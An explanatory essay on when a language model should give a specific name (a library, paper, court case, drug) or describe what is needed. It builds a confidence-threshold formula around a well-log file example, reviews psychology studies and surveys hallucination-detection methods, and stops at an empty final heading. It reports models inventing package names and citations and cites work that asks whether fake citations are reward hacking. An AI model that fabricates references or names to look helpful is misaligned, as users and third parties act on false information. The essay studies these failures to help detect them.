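# Naming a specific thing or describing what is needed: how a language model should choose

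## The choice between a name and a description

People use language models to find things such as software packages, papers, statutes, drugs and people to contact. The model can name a specific thing, or it can describe the kind of thing that would meet the need and leave the user to find it. A correct name is usually better than a description, but a wrong name can be much worse, because the user may install the wrong package, cite the wrong paper or take the wrong drug.

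Take one request. A user has a folder of LAS files and wants a Python library that reads them. LAS here stands for Log ASCII Standard, a text format for measurements that geologists take down a borehole, and the Canadian Well Logging Society publishes its specification. A model could give any of these answers:

1. "Use lasio."
2. "I think the library is lasio, but I'm not certain of the name, so check it before you install anything."
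3. "I looked this up. The documentation for lasio describes a package that reads and writes LAS well logs, in versions 1.2 and 2.0 of the format."
4. "Search PyPI for a package that reads Log ASCII Standard well logs. Skip the ones for lidar: laser-scan files use the same three letters, but the format is a different one."
5. "I don't know which library does that."

The bare name happens to be right, since lasio is a real package that does this job. But the model may have had excellent grounds for naming it or hardly any, and a reader can't tell which from the two words alone.

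The name "lasio" refers to a specific artifact, meaning one identifiable thing. Papers, court cases, statutes, drugs and people are also specific artifacts. "Search PyPI for a package that reads well logs" is a description because it gives the kind of thing that would meet the need without identifying one. It can still name PyPI, the Python Package Index, because the user didn't ask for an index. PyPI is a registry, an authoritative list that anyone can use to check a name. The answer that begins "I looked this up" relies on retrieval, which means the model fetched a document and answered from that instead of from memory.

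In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) count both "I don't know" and replies that the available information is insufficient as abstentions. They distinguish abstention, which depends on whether the model can answer, from the refusal of a harmful request, which looks similar but depends on whether the model should answer.

Grain is how precise an answer is, from fine (one named thing) to coarse (a broad class). "lasio" is fine, "a Python package for well logs" is coarser, and "some scientific software" is too coarse to be useful. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) illustrates the idea with Einstein's date of birth. Suppose a model, asked several times, gives different days and months but always the year 1879. It can answer "1879" instead of gambling on one of the dates or leaving out the year by declining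 to answer.

Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, name the move to a less specific answer after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation requires and asserts only what he knows. For example, someone who can't quite place the name Allan Peiper may still be able to call him a cyclist, an Australian or, failing that, a person. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses the term "selective abstraction" for making only the uncertain parts of a text less specific.

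These examples apply only partly to the borehole request. The year 1879 answers some of the question about Einstein, but "a Python library that reads LAS files" answers none of the user's question because it more or less repeats it. A description has to add something that the request lacked. The one in the list adds a place to search and a warning about lidar, and without those it would amount to an abstention.

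A hedge, by contrast, lowers the stated confidence without making the claim less specific. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" leaves the reader guessing whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. "I think it's lasio" has the same problem. The doubt might concern the spelling, whether the package reads this format, or whether the package exists, and the user would want to do something different in each case.

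### How a model produces a name from memory

A model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole common word or part of a rare one. For example, "lasio" might be written as "las" followed by "io". At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, usually one of the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

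The model doesn't consult a list of packages during this loop unless someone has connected it to a search tool. It relies on a very large set of numbers, learned in training, that make some continuations more probable than others. If lasio often appeared near well logs in the training text, "io" will get most of the probability after "las". If it seldom did, the probability will be spread over "io", "py", "reader" and whatever else tends to follow in package names. The program still picks one. As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains, models are trained to always guess the next word, so the hard part is getting them *not* to make things up.

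A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal workings of their model Claude as it wrote a rhyming couplet, and found that it had chosen the rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. But planning to use a name doesn't mean the model has checked that the name is right.

The user never sees the probabilities, so a name that received nearly all of the probability reads the same as one that was barely more likely than the alternatives. An invented name also tends to look right, because the model has learned how people name things even where it has not learned the particular name. The real Python packages for files with this extension include lasio, laspy, las-py, pylas and lascheck. A reader could make up half a dozen more plausible names from this list, and so can a model. The risk of an invented name is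 greatest when the real name rarely appeared in the training text.

Scholarly references have more parts, so this can happen in more ways. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references that list real-sounding surnames from the right field as co-authors, though they never wrote together, or that attach a respectable journal to a title it never published. Some of the titles closely paraphrase real ones. A reader who looks over each part separately finds nothing odd, because only the combination fails to match any publication.

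An abstention comes out of the same loop as a name. Nguyen and colleagues express the choice as a subtraction. They take the highest score among all the tokens that could begin an ordinary answer, *z*(answer), and the highest score among those that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know", *z*(abstain), both before the model has written anything. The margin is

Δ = *z*(answer) − *z*(abstain)

and the model leans towards answering when Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining when it is negative. Every token that does not begin an abstention sits on the answering side. A bare guess and a careful description therefore count alike, and the margin cannot be used to tell which of them the model is about to write.

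### Four ways a name can fail

People often use "hallucination" for any wrong name, but different kinds of wrong names affect the user at different times and need different checks.

A model that gives a specific name may name something that doesn't exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) applies a textbook definition of hallucination, a response "not faithful to the facts of the world", to code by including existing libraries among those facts. By that definition, a model hallucinates when it names a library that doesn't exist, calls a function that a real library lacks, or passes a function a parameter it doesn't have. So the answer "use lasio" can be correct even when the sample code beneath it is wrong. Users tend to discover an invented package name early, when the install command can't find the package.

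The name may be real but unsuitable, which makes it a wrong real name: the thing exists but does not do, or does not contain, what the answer claims. For the borehole request, laspy would be such a name. It is a well-documented Python library for LAS files, but its LAS files are lidar point clouds from laser surveys. The two formats share an extension and little else, and lasio's documentation directs lidar users to laspy. Another library, las-py (*A zero-dependency python library for reading/parsing canadian well-log files (.Las files)*), does read well logs. Its name differs from laspy's by one hyphen, and programmers use it by importing a class called Laspy. A user who gets laspy by mistake can install it and read its documentation, and may not discover the error until they open a file.

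Suitability also comes in degrees. The lasio documentation recommends that most people start with welly, a package that uses lasio to read the files and does much more with the data afterwards. For people who only want to check whether a file meets the specification, it recommends lascheck. "lasio" was therefore a slightly worse answer for some users than one of these packages would have been, but the model could not tell from the request which users those were.

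With papers, the equivalent is a reference whose bibliographic details are all correct but which doesn't support the sentence that cites it. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) treats this as a separate level, above errors in those details. Somebody has to read the paper to catch the problem, because confirming that the paper exists won't reveal it.

A model can also give the right name with the wrong details. The lasio package works with versions 1.2 and 2.0 of the format, and its developers are still working on support for version 3, so a user told that it fully supports version 3 would have the right package but be misled about what it can do. The wrong detail could also be the year, an author or the journal in a reference, or the dose in an answer about a drug.

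The line between a wrong detail and an invented name is not obvious. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) draws it by whether the reference still identifies one real work. A reference with a garbled author surname but the correct title, year and venue counts as real. If the list of authors belongs to a different real paper, the reference counts as fabricated, because it would lead the reader to the wrong work. Likewise, a dead DOI (the permanent identifier publishers give a paper) on an otherwise sound reference is an error of detail, but a live DOI that leads to another paper makes the reference a fabrication. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) gives a reason to worry more about the live DOI, since a reviewer who clicks on it reaches a real paper and may look no further.

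*CiteAudit* (2026) is stricter and classes an invalid identifier as a hallucination even when everything else is correct. The more lenient rule seems better for someone trying to find the source, since a reference with an invalid DOI can still lead to the paper. The lenient rule works less well when the user will act on the detail itself. For example, naming the right drug doesn't help a patient who is given ten times the right dose.

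Finally, the name may be out of date. If the files had been lidar scans after all, pylas would once have been a reasonable answer. Its developer, Thomas Montaigu, has since deprecated it in favour of laspy 2.0 and archived the project in August 2022. According to the notice at the top of pylas, users of recent versions should need to do little more than replace "pylas" with "laspy" in their code. The old PyPI page, Montaigu's *pylas 0.4.3*, still has an install command and sample code, so pylas would pass a check that only confirms the package exists. Even a model that gives the current name could write code that no longer runs if it learned from older examples, because version 2.0.0 took in most of pylas and changed parts of the interface, according to the changelog in laspy's *Native Python ASPRS LAS read/write library*.

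When a journal retracts a paper, a legislature repeals a statute, or a manufacturer takes a drug off the market, the text that praised it beforehand remains. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) finds retracted papers in peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers for training language models. A model trained on such a collection can recall every detail of a retracted paper correctly, so more careful recall would not solve the problem.

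### What each kind of answer gives the user

A user can act on a name immediately, by typing "lasio" into an install command, looking up a case by name in a legal database, or asking a pharmacist about a specific drug. This matters most to people who don't know the field and would not recognise the right thing in a list of search results.

Anyone can also check a name, even if they know nothing about boreholes. They can see whether PyPI has a package with that name and whether its documentation mentions well logs. A doubtful name is therefore still somewhat useful if the user knows it is doubtful, because checking one package is quicker than an open search. Different errors need different checks, though. Looking up the name in a registry would expose an invented package, but it wouldn't rule out laspy or pylas, which exist but don't read well logs.

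A description is harder to check than a name, since there is no single entry to compare it with, but it can stay true when the model's memory is patchy. A model may remember that Python packages for well logs exist, and that people confuse the format with lidar, without reliably remembering what any of the packages is called. It can put what it remembers into a description and leave out the rest, whereas a name has to be right in every character. A description can still be wrong. "A Python library that reads every version of the format and repairs damaged files" contains no name, but it may describe something that nobody has made. Even when the description is accurate, the user still has to do the searching.

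The rules that developers write for their models cover most of these answers but include little about describing. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since revised the document, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions for Claude in Anthropic's own apps, tell the model to flag a name it cannot verify, suggest a web search when it is unsure, and admit that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for an answer.

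Neither the ranking nor that set of instructions has a separate place for an answer that helps without naming anything. A true and useful description presumably belongs above no answer. Whether it belongs above or below a hedged right name is harder to settle, and would depend on how easily the user can run the check. OpenAI's ranking also puts the confident wrong answer at the bottom without indicating how much worse it is than the others. How sure a model should be before it gives a name depends on that difference.

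## Setting the threshold for giving a name

Suppose a model has a candidate name and must either give it or describe what the user needs. Let *p* be the probability that the name is right. Let *b* be what the user gains from a right name over a description, and *c* what the user loses from a wrong name compared with a description. The description then counts as zero, and giving the name is worth, on average,

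*p*·*b* − (1 − *p*)·*c*

This is more than zero whenever *p* is greater than

*c* / (*b* + *c*)

which is the confidence threshold.

For the borehole request, *b* and *c* can be measured in minutes. Suppose a user with a good description needs ten minutes to find the package. A right name saves that time, so *b* is 10. A wrong name wastes 40 minutes on installing, reading and puzzling before the same search begins, so *c* is 40 and the threshold is 40/50, or 0.80. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *b*. If a wrong name wastes as much time as a right one saves, the model should give any name that is more likely right than wrong. If it wastes nine times as much, the threshold is 0.90, and at 99 times it is 0.99.

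A model with a search tool can also check the name first. Say that the lookup costs *v* and exposes every wrong name, after which the model gives a description instead. A right name still earns *b*, and a wrong one now earns nothing where it would have lost *c*, so looking up is worth

*p*·*b* − *v*

Checking the name first is better than giving it unchecked when *v* is less than (1 − *p*)·*c*, the average loss that the check prevents. It is better than giving a description without checking when *v* is less than *p*·*b*. The second condition fails only when the lookup is slow or the name is very unlikely to be right.

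This comparison of two users relies on invented figures. One user wants the Python library, and the other is a lawyer who wants a case to cite in a court filing. In both cases the name is 95% likely to be right, a right name saves ten minutes, and a lookup takes half a minute. If the name is wrong, the lawyer would spend 990 minutes, or about two working days, correcting the filing and explaining the mistake.

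| | Library suggestion | Court filing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a wrong name (*c*) | 40 | 990 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Value of giving the name unchecked | 7.5 | −40 |
| Value of looking it up first | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Value of describing | 0 | 0 |

If the model can't look anything up, it should name the library but describe the case, even though it is equally sure of both names. If it can, it should check both names. This includes the library's, although the model's confidence in it is well above the threshold, because passing the threshold only means that giving the name is better than giving a description.

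If a lookup takes half a minute, it is the best choice for the library whenever *p* is between 5% and 98.75%, and for the filing up to 99.95%. The threshold therefore matters most when the model has no search tool or the search is slow. At *p* = 0.95, a lookup is worth doing if it takes up to two minutes for the library, or up to nine and a half for the filing.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that every description is safe. If a description has probability *f* of being false, and a false one wastes *d* minutes of the user's time, then describing is worth −*f*·*d* and the threshold for naming drops to (*c* − *f*·*d*)/(*b* + *c*). If one description in ten is false and wastes 20 minutes, the library threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.76. This change is small, but it would be larger if the model's descriptions were as error-prone as its names.

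A more serious problem is that a lookup can miss names that are real but wrong, such as laspy. If it misses a share *m* of the wrong names, its value falls to *p*·*b* − (1 − *p*)·*m*·*c* − *v*. If it misses half, looking up the library is worth 8.0, which is still better than not checking. For the court filing, the value falls from 9.0 to about −16, which is worse than describing. At these figures, the check must catch at least 82% of wrong names for a checked name to serve the lawyer better than a description, so a check that only confirms that the case exists may not be enough.

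The formula also errs in the other direction, because it assumes that a failed check leaves the model with only a description. The search that shows a name is wrong often turns up the right one too, and then the user still gets most of *b*.

When a wrong name also harms people outside the conversation, a model that sets *c* only by what its user stands to lose will name too freely. Opposing counsel and the judge may spend hours looking for a case that doesn't exist, and a person whom the model wrongly names may never learn why strangers are writing to them. Suppose the lawyer loses 200 of the 990 minutes and other people lose the rest. The threshold is about 0.95 if the model counts only the lawyer's time and 0.99 if it counts everyone's, so a name with a 97% chance of being right would pass the first threshold but fail the second.

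An injury also can't be measured in minutes. To apply the rule, someone would have to say how many saved searches justify one wrong drug, and few people would want to. In practice, the threshold is then so close to 1 that a model should not give any name from memory.

### Judging the stakes from the request

The model usually has to guess *c*. People do this by considering who is asking and why. *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) argues that the precision people aim for depends on what the questioner already knows and how they will use the answer. Its example is the question "when were you born?", which calls for one kind of answer in casual conversation and another on an insurance form.

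A request to a language model often contains similar clues. "I'm filing this on Friday" means that a wrong case will reach a court, and after a question about a child's dose, someone may act on the answer within minutes. The setting matters too, since a coding agent that runs the install command itself may act on a name before anyone reads it. It also helps to consider how soon the user would notice a mistake, because *c* tends to grow with the delay.

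Many requests give no such clue. "Find me a case on landlord liability" could come from a student or from a lawyer with a deadline. The model should then set *c* to the average loss, weighted by how likely each kind of user is. If nine in ten of these users would lose 40 minutes and one in ten would lose 990, the average is 135 and the threshold is 0.93. Using the typical user's loss would give 0.80, and averaging the two thresholds would give 0.82. Both are too low, because the few lawyers account for most of the expected loss.

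A reliable lookup avoids much of this difficulty, since *c* does not appear in *p*·*b* − *v*. A model that can check names easily and thoroughly hardly needs to know what the user will do with them. The stakes matter more when the check is less reliable.

If no lookup is available, the model can ask what the name is for, which takes a little of the user's time, or give the name and mark it as unsure, which leaves the lookup to the user. If the user's check takes three minutes and catches every wrong name, the marked name is worth 6.5 in both worked examples. That is slightly worse than an unmarked name for the library and far better for the filing. But if only half of the lawyers check, the average value for the filing is about −17, and the model should describe the case instead.

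### How people choose when they answer from memory

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in people. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) reports three experiments at the University of Haifa, with 40, 32 and 32 students. The students answered 40 general-knowledge questions about quantities and dates, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. They had to give a fine answer and a coarse answer to each question. For the Berlin Wall, these were spans of two years and ten years. Then they went back and chose which of the two answers to submit. In the first two experiments, they were asked to imagine themselves as expert witnesses before a government committee.

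The students chose the fine answer 41%, 30% and 24% of the time in the three experiments. They had some sense of when to choose it. In the first experiment, the fine answers they submitted were right 50% of the time, while those they held back would have been right only 21%.

In the second and third experiments the students also rated their confidence in every answer, so the researchers could compare two explanations of how they chose between a fine and a coarse answer. The students might have submitted the fine answer whenever their confidence in it passed a fixed level, or they might have compared the expected values of the two answers. In the third experiment, the fixed-level explanation correctly predicted about 90% of the choices, and the expected-value explanation correctly predicted 76%.

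That experiment also varied the reward for a right fine answer, which was two shekels on half of the questions and five on the rest. A right coarse answer earned one shekel, and any wrong answer lost one. The higher reward lowered the students' average threshold from 0.74 to 0.58, which is the direction that *c*/(*b* + *c*) predicts when *b* goes up.

The students did not lower their threshold far enough, though. To earn the most on the five-shekel questions, a student should have submitted the fine answer whenever it seemed at least a third as likely to be right as the coarse one, but the students required it to seem roughly two-thirds as likely. They also gained almost nothing by responding to the stakes. When the researchers rescored the choices with the two pay scales swapped, average winnings fell only from 14.6 shekels to 14.0.

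They were also overconfident. In the second experiment, they gave the fine-grained answers they submitted an average 77% chance of being right, but only 54% were right. A threshold does little good if the probability estimates are that far off.

The students' coarse answers were wrong 25%, 35% and 38% of the time, so being vague did not prevent errors. But because Goldsmith and colleagues had chosen the spans to make about 70% of coarse answers right, these figures do not show how often people's vague answers are wrong in general.

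In these experiments someone else had fixed the two levels of precision. Ackerman and Goldsmith instead let 24 students make their answers as wide as they liked and asked them to be as helpful as possible to a friend. Half of the 40 questions were moderately difficult and half were very hard. The students were right on 63% of the moderate questions and 37% of the hard ones, and they knew they were less sure of the hard ones. If a confidence threshold were all that mattered, they would have widened their answers to the hard questions until they felt sure enough.

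The researchers estimated each student's threshold from the pattern of confidence ratings, and the thresholds averaged 69%. By that estimate, the students broke their own threshold on 45% of the hard questions and 27% of the moderate ones. A second method gave higher figures, 56% and 35%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but both methods showed a gap between hard and moderate questions. A similar gap appeared in another group of students, who answered only hard questions after reading a short text that contained half of the answers. They broke their threshold less often on the questions whose answers they had just read.

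Ackerman and Goldsmith explain this with a second threshold, for how informative an answer must be. Someone who has no idea how many countries Africa has could safely say "between 5 and 200", but people don't talk like that. When no answer is both likely enough and informative enough, they tend to choose an informative answer over a likely one. The researchers suggest that this is partly because a uselessly vague answer is embarrassing at once, while a wrong one may be discovered much later or never.

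In a further experiment, the students could also answer "don't know". They did so on 45% of the hard questions and 30% of the moderate ones, and overall they broke their threshold 17% of the time, down from about 35%. Many of the earlier violations apparently happened because the students had no respectable way to decline.

The threshold *c*/(*b* + *c*) assumes that the model can give a useful description. If its best description only repeats the request, a right name helps the user more. Suppose the borehole user would need 30 minutes to find the package unaided, but only ten with a good description. Without that description, *b* rises from 10 to 30 and the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.57. A less certain name is then worth giving, provided that a wrong one does no more harm than before. In the court filing, the same change only lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.97, so a model with nothing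 useful to say about the case should usually admit that.

### Good guesses and informativeness

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) argues that trading accuracy for informativeness makes a guess good. In its main example, Latif is choosing between four law schools. Based on past applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess even though it is probably wrong. "Not Yale" is much more likely to be true, but it is a strange guess. "Yale or Harvard" also sounds better than "Yale, Stanford or NYU", although the second is slightly more likely to be true (70% against 68%).

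They score a guess by multiplying its probability by a reward for being specific:

*p* · *J*^*q*

Here *q* is the share of the possible answers that the guess rules out, and *J*, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser values informativeness. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its *q* is 3/4. When *J* is 5, the best guess is "Yale or Harvard", which scores 1.52, compared with 1.32 for the three likeliest schools together, 1.27 for "Yale" and 1 for all four. When *J* is above about 10, the best guess is "Yale". When *J* is 1, only truth counts, and the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four. "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is never the best guess, because replacing Stanford or NYU with Harvard makes the guess more probable and no less specific.

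This resembles the threshold rule. The guess that covers all four schools is certain to be true and scores 1, while any false guess scores 0. Compared with that safe answer, a single name gains *J*^*q* − 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Putting those values into *c*/(*b* + *c*) gives a threshold of 1/*J*^*q*.

Dorst and Mandelkern resist reading a low *J* as a sign of high stakes, although it could be read that way. They point out that if someone threatens to punch you for a mistake, you would be sensible to keep quiet, but you would still have a best guess. Their theory is mainly about the guess a person holds, and whether to say it out loud can depend on other things. The trade-off could help a language model choose between one name, a short list of names and a broader answer, but it can't replace *c* in deciding whether the lawyer should see the name at all.

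The formula also cannot account for some patterns in the guesses people make. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, imagine drawing a ball from a box with five red balls, three green, three yellow and one blue. "Red" seems a fair guess, and so does "red, green or yellow", but "red or green" seems odd. Under the formula, anyone who values informativeness enough to prefer "red" to "red or green" must also prefer "red or green" to "red, green or yellow".

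Their own explanation is that a guess gives the listener a rough picture of all the chances. "Red or green" suggests that green is more likely than yellow, which is false. They asked people to compose guesses about 13 such boxes and analysed the answers of 64 participants. For the box with five, three, three and one, most people named either one colour or three, and fewer named two. Across all the boxes, their model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of people making each guess, compared with 0.93 for the trade-off.

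This is not decisive, because a group could show the pattern even if everyone in it followed the formula, with some people valuing informativeness highly and others hardly at all. When Quillien and colleagues fitted the models to each person separately, the trade-off fitted 27 people best and their own model fitted 15 best. They suggest that the trade-off did well partly because some people always clicked on a single colour to save effort. Their earlier study, in which people rated ready-made guesses, is stronger evidence against the formula, because some individuals rated both a shorter and a longer guess above the one in between.

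Giving only one name suggests that the model prefers it to the alternatives. If lasio and las-py seem equally likely to suit the user, the model has no grounds for that preference. Giving both names would be more accurate, and if one didn't work, the user would know what to try next.

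## Judging whether a remembered name is real

The threshold rule needs an estimate of *p*, the probability that the name is right. *p* is usually high for things the training text mentioned thousands of times, but it can be very low for rare things.

### Facts that appear only once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so a model can't work out the date from other people's. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

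The result applies to base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained to be assistants. On facts like these, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample leaves out. Suppose a birdwatcher notes every bird that visits a garden, and one sighting in five is of a species that appears in the notes only once. Then about one in five future sightings will probably be of a species that isn't in the notes. Likewise, if many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many of the birthdays people ask about probably never appeared in it. The model has to guess those, and a guess is right about one time in 365.

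To state this exactly, suppose the training text consists of *N* examples, each a question with a response. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's confidence and how often it is right. With *s* at 0.20 and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples they subtract more than 90 points, so the formula guarantees nothing.

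The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that each right answer is picked at random, independently of the others. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when the text contains mistakes or states facts in several ways. But a badly calibrated model can escape the bound. For example, one that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors and has a large δ. The result therefore doesn't prove that an assistant must invent things, and the same paper proposes scoring models in a way that would reward them for admitting doubt.

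Names are also less arbitrary than birthdays because they follow patterns, which help the model narrow down the options but make its wrong guesses more convincing. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", DeepSeek's model gave a title about algebraic methods, and Llama's was about learning and playing games. All three sound like real theses, but none had the right title or year.

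The result describes an average over many facts, so it can't be used to determine whether a model has learned the name "lasio" or is making it up. The model or its developer needs a signal from the particular case to judge that.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the probability of each token in the name, which the model calculates anyway. A name whose tokens all had high probability may be more trustworthy than one whose tokens were only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

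*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. Another model with web search labelled the names, dates, citations and similar details in Llama's answers as supported or not. The paper then measured how well several signals separated the two groups, using AUC, the probability that a signal rates a randomly chosen unsupported detail as more suspect than a randomly chosen supported one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

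| Signal | Short trivia answers | Long factual answers | Long medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How improbable the chosen tokens were | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| How widely the probability was spread at each token | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| How much repeated answers disagreed in meaning | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

All three signals are fairly good on short answers and much weaker on long ones. One likely reason is that a token's probability depends on the wording as well as the facts. A fact the model has learned well can still be phrased in a dozen ways, which splits the probability among them. An invented name, by contrast, can be probable because of the wording before it. Once a model has written "A Survey of", the name of the research field is a very probable continuation whether or not anyone has written that survey.

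Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers, can weaken the signal further. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after this stage. The earlier version's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the later version's matched less closely.

The test in the last row of the table is to ask the model the same question several times. A program then groups the answers by meaning and measures their spread, known as semantic entropy. For five answers, the entropy is 0 if they all agree and about 1.61 if they all differ. Kalai's three birthdays would have failed this test because they were all different.

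Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured how much repeated answers varied in Bielik, a family of fairly small Polish models. Each model answered five times about each of 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The largest model's answers varied most for the obscure athletes (an average spread of 1.29), less for the invented ones (0.97) and least for the famous ones (0.26). Disagreement between answers can show that a model has little information about a name, but it may not distinguish an obscure real name from an invented one.

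Repeated sampling is harder to interpret for a recommendation, which can have several right answers, than for a question with a single answer, such as who wrote a particular paper. A model that suggests lasio three times and welly twice has not necessarily made a mistake, and one that suggests laspy all five times is wrong despite being consistent.

### Asking the model about the name

A developer can also have the model write a name and then question the model about it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked each of six models for 1,000 titles of computer science papers and books, and searched the web for each exact title. The search found no match for 47% of the titles from GPT-4, the best of the six. These models are old, so the failure rates are out of date, but the ways the checks failed are still instructive.

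In one check, researchers asked the model directly, ten times, whether the paper existed and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. With the best of three wordings, this score separated GPT-4's real titles from its invented ones with an AUC of 0.887. The check tended to fail on plausible-sounding titles, such as those of surveys and book chapters.

The other check was to ask the model in three separate sessions who wrote the paper, then have it compare the lists of authors. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions. A model that has invented a title has no authors to remember, so its answers should differ. For GPT-4, this check had an AUC of 0.878, about the same as the direct question. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking about the authors worked better. Combining the two checks gave the best results for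 every model, though neither check was much use on the smallest Llama model.

Asking who wrote a work fails when an invented title resembles a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named the people who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check can also reject a real paper if the model remembers the title but not who wrote it. A variation is to ask several different models the same question.

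Neither check relies on the model's stated confidence. Models may hardly ever express doubt unless asked. Of the 2,520 answers the Bielik models gave about athletes in Brzezinka's study, a third were invented, two were refusals and one was a hedge. Asking directly may not help much. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked a small model from Google's Gemma 2 family whether it was sure it knew various people, films, songs and cities. It leaned towards "yes" even for the ones it knew nothing about.

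A stated confidence such as "90% sure" has the same weakness. The model produces it token by token, as it does the name, and nothing in that process guarantees that nine in ten such names will be real. To check, a developer would have to collect many names that the model gave with "90%" confidence and count how many were real. Every signal here needs the same check, because the threshold rule requires a probability and AUC measures only how well a signal ranks names.

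### How well known the thing is

A model is more likely to have learned a name correctly if the name is famous. Niimi (2026) measured this with citations in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. He asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and checked all 100 references by hand on Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing.

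The value of *p* therefore depends on what counts as right. Someone who only wants to find a suitable paper could use 83 of the 100 references, while someone pasting them into a bibliography could use 15.

References to real papers were more accurate when the papers had more citations. The correlation between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity of the generated reference to the true one was 0.75. The fitted curve was halfway between the least and most accurate references at about 90 citations. Niimi estimates that near-perfect recall begins at about 1,200 citations, because the least-cited paper in the group of almost flawless references had 1,248.

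These figures are rough guides from one model and one field, and 1,200 citations didn't guarantee a correct reference. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal and last author for a paper with more than 12,000 citations. It also merged Ian Goodfellow's famous, similarly titled works on generative adversarial networks into a review article that he never wrote. A famous thing can be harder to recall than its fame suggests when there are others like it, and the various packages for LAS files have the same problem on a smaller scale.

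A paper also has to be better known for the model to recall some details than others. In the 68 partly wrong references, titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals started to improve only at around 1,000. The year's accuracy was unrelated to citation count, and Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was active. For the follow-up questions in the last section of tests, Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding one about the year or the venue, but Niimi's results indicate that the first author would be a better choice for less-cited papers.

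Fame affects what a model gets right about people, too. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) sorted Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities into ten groups by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. The largest Bielik model answered correctly 6% of the time for the least-viewed group and 68% for the most-viewed, so almost a third of its answers were wrong even in the top group.

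*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers evidence against the idea that models go wrong because they prefer famous names. When models had to choose between two scientists, they made fewer errors if the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one GPT setting, for example, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper attributes errors to links that models form between particular names and particular institutions, awards or fields, which can override what the question asks. In the borehole request, a strong link between "LAS" and laspy could likewise lead a model to name laspy even though the user mentioned boreholes.

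Fame is of limited use for judging whether a remembered name is real, because a model has to look up a paper's citation count or a package's download figures, and doing so also reveals whether the thing exists. From memory, the model can only go by how familiar the name is. Researchers have found traces of that familiarity inside models.

### Signals inside the model

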